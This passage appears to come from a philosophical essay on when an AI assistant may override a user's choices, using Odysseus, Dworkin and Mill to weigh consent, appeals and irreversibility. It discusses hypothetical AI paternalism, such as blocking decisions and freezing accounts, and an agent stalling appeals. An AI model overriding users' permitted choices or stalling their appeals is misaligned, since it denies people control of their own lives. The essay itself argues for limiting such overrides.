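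A woman tells her assistant to make every decision for her from now on, and to ignore her if she ever asks for control back. This is the nearest modern equivalent of the slavery contract Mill discussed, and it would limit her future choices more than almost any other decision could. The assistant can give her all the advice she wants and refuse only the instruction to ignore her later. She can then follow its advice every day for the rest of her life, or stop whenever she likes. Refusing that one instruction is enough to protect her future choices, so the assistant doesn't need to override her present ones.

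The case is harder if she can surrender her choices without anyone's continuing help, such as by taking a drug that would leave her permanently unable to form plans. Refusing to enforce an agreement would achieve nothing, because she would never ask to be free. A waiting period and a serious attempt to talk to her seem justified, as Dworkin suggested for suicide, and the assistant may decline to supply the drug. If she is still determined after that, the case for blocking her depends on the claim that future choice matters more than her right to decide. That claim is difficult to accept here and reject for the patient who refuses blood, since both women lose all future choice. One difference is that treating the patient would interfere with her body, while blocking the drug leaves the other woman's body alone. That may justify a longer delay, but it seems too slight to justify a permanent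 block.

### Consent, appeal and reversal when the agent is an AI

Overriding someone's choice can be legitimate if they consented in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, because he knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them. Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore Odysseus even if he says he has changed his mind, since this is the change he wanted to guard against. The fourth premise holds in this case because Odysseus's earlier consent removes the objection to overriding him.

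Odysseus's agreement with his crew is also narrow. He names the danger and the restriction, and the ship will pass the Sirens within hours. A woman who tells her assistant to refuse casino payments after midnight gives similar consent. Someone who ticks a box allowing an assistant to "protect her long-term interests" sets no such limits. Humboldt's time limit on contracts for personal services would be sensible here too. If permission to override her lapsed every few months, she would have regular chances to withdraw it without having to persuade the assistant that she meant it.

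Some overrides affect many people at once, so those people cannot each consent separately. Begon would let them decide by vote, within limits. She thinks a majority could require a harmless vaccine against a serious but rarely fatal disease, but probably not one that left half the recipients infertile, because that would remove some people's control over a central part of their lives. Similarly, the residents of a block of flats could vote for an agent to lock the shared roof at night, but their vote would not entitle the agent to keep a resident in her flat for her own good.

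Appeals give people a chance to overturn wrongful blocks. In the earlier example, the agent blocked 95 mistakes and 495 sound decisions. If everyone appealed to a human reviewer who judged 90% of each kind correctly, about 86 mistakes and 50 sound decisions would remain blocked. The share of wrongful blocks would fall from 84% to 37%, which is still well short of Dworkin's standard. A second copy of the same model would be a less useful reviewer because it would tend to repeat the original errors.

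Who bears the burden of proof matters as much as who reviews the appeal. Dworkin puts it on the authorities, so the agent should have to give its evidence, rather than the woman having to prove that she is wise. The appeal also has to finish while her decision can still take effect. A capability-maximising agent may gain by stalling, so it must not be able to extend the time limit.

Before overriding a choice, an agent has to consider what could become irreversible if it acts and if it doesn't. Allowing only overrides that the agent can undo later isn't enough, because the person may lose an opportunity in the meantime. Freezing an account for a day is easy to undo, whereas a lost investment may not be. But if the friend finds another investor that afternoon, the woman has permanently lost her chance to own part of the restaurant. Similarly, if her father dies while the agent is protecting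 her savings, she can't take the trip with him next year.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse when the same model works for many people. A friend who wrongly hides one person's car keys can hand them back. If a million people each make one irreversible decision a year, an assistant with the error rates above would block about 49,500 sound decisions, and a fault introduced by an update could affect all its users on the same day. Restoring access to their accounts would not bring back the opportunities they had missed. When an assistant briefly holds a decision to check that a person means it, the safer default is therefore to let the decision take effect when the time runs out, unless she has withdrawn it herself.
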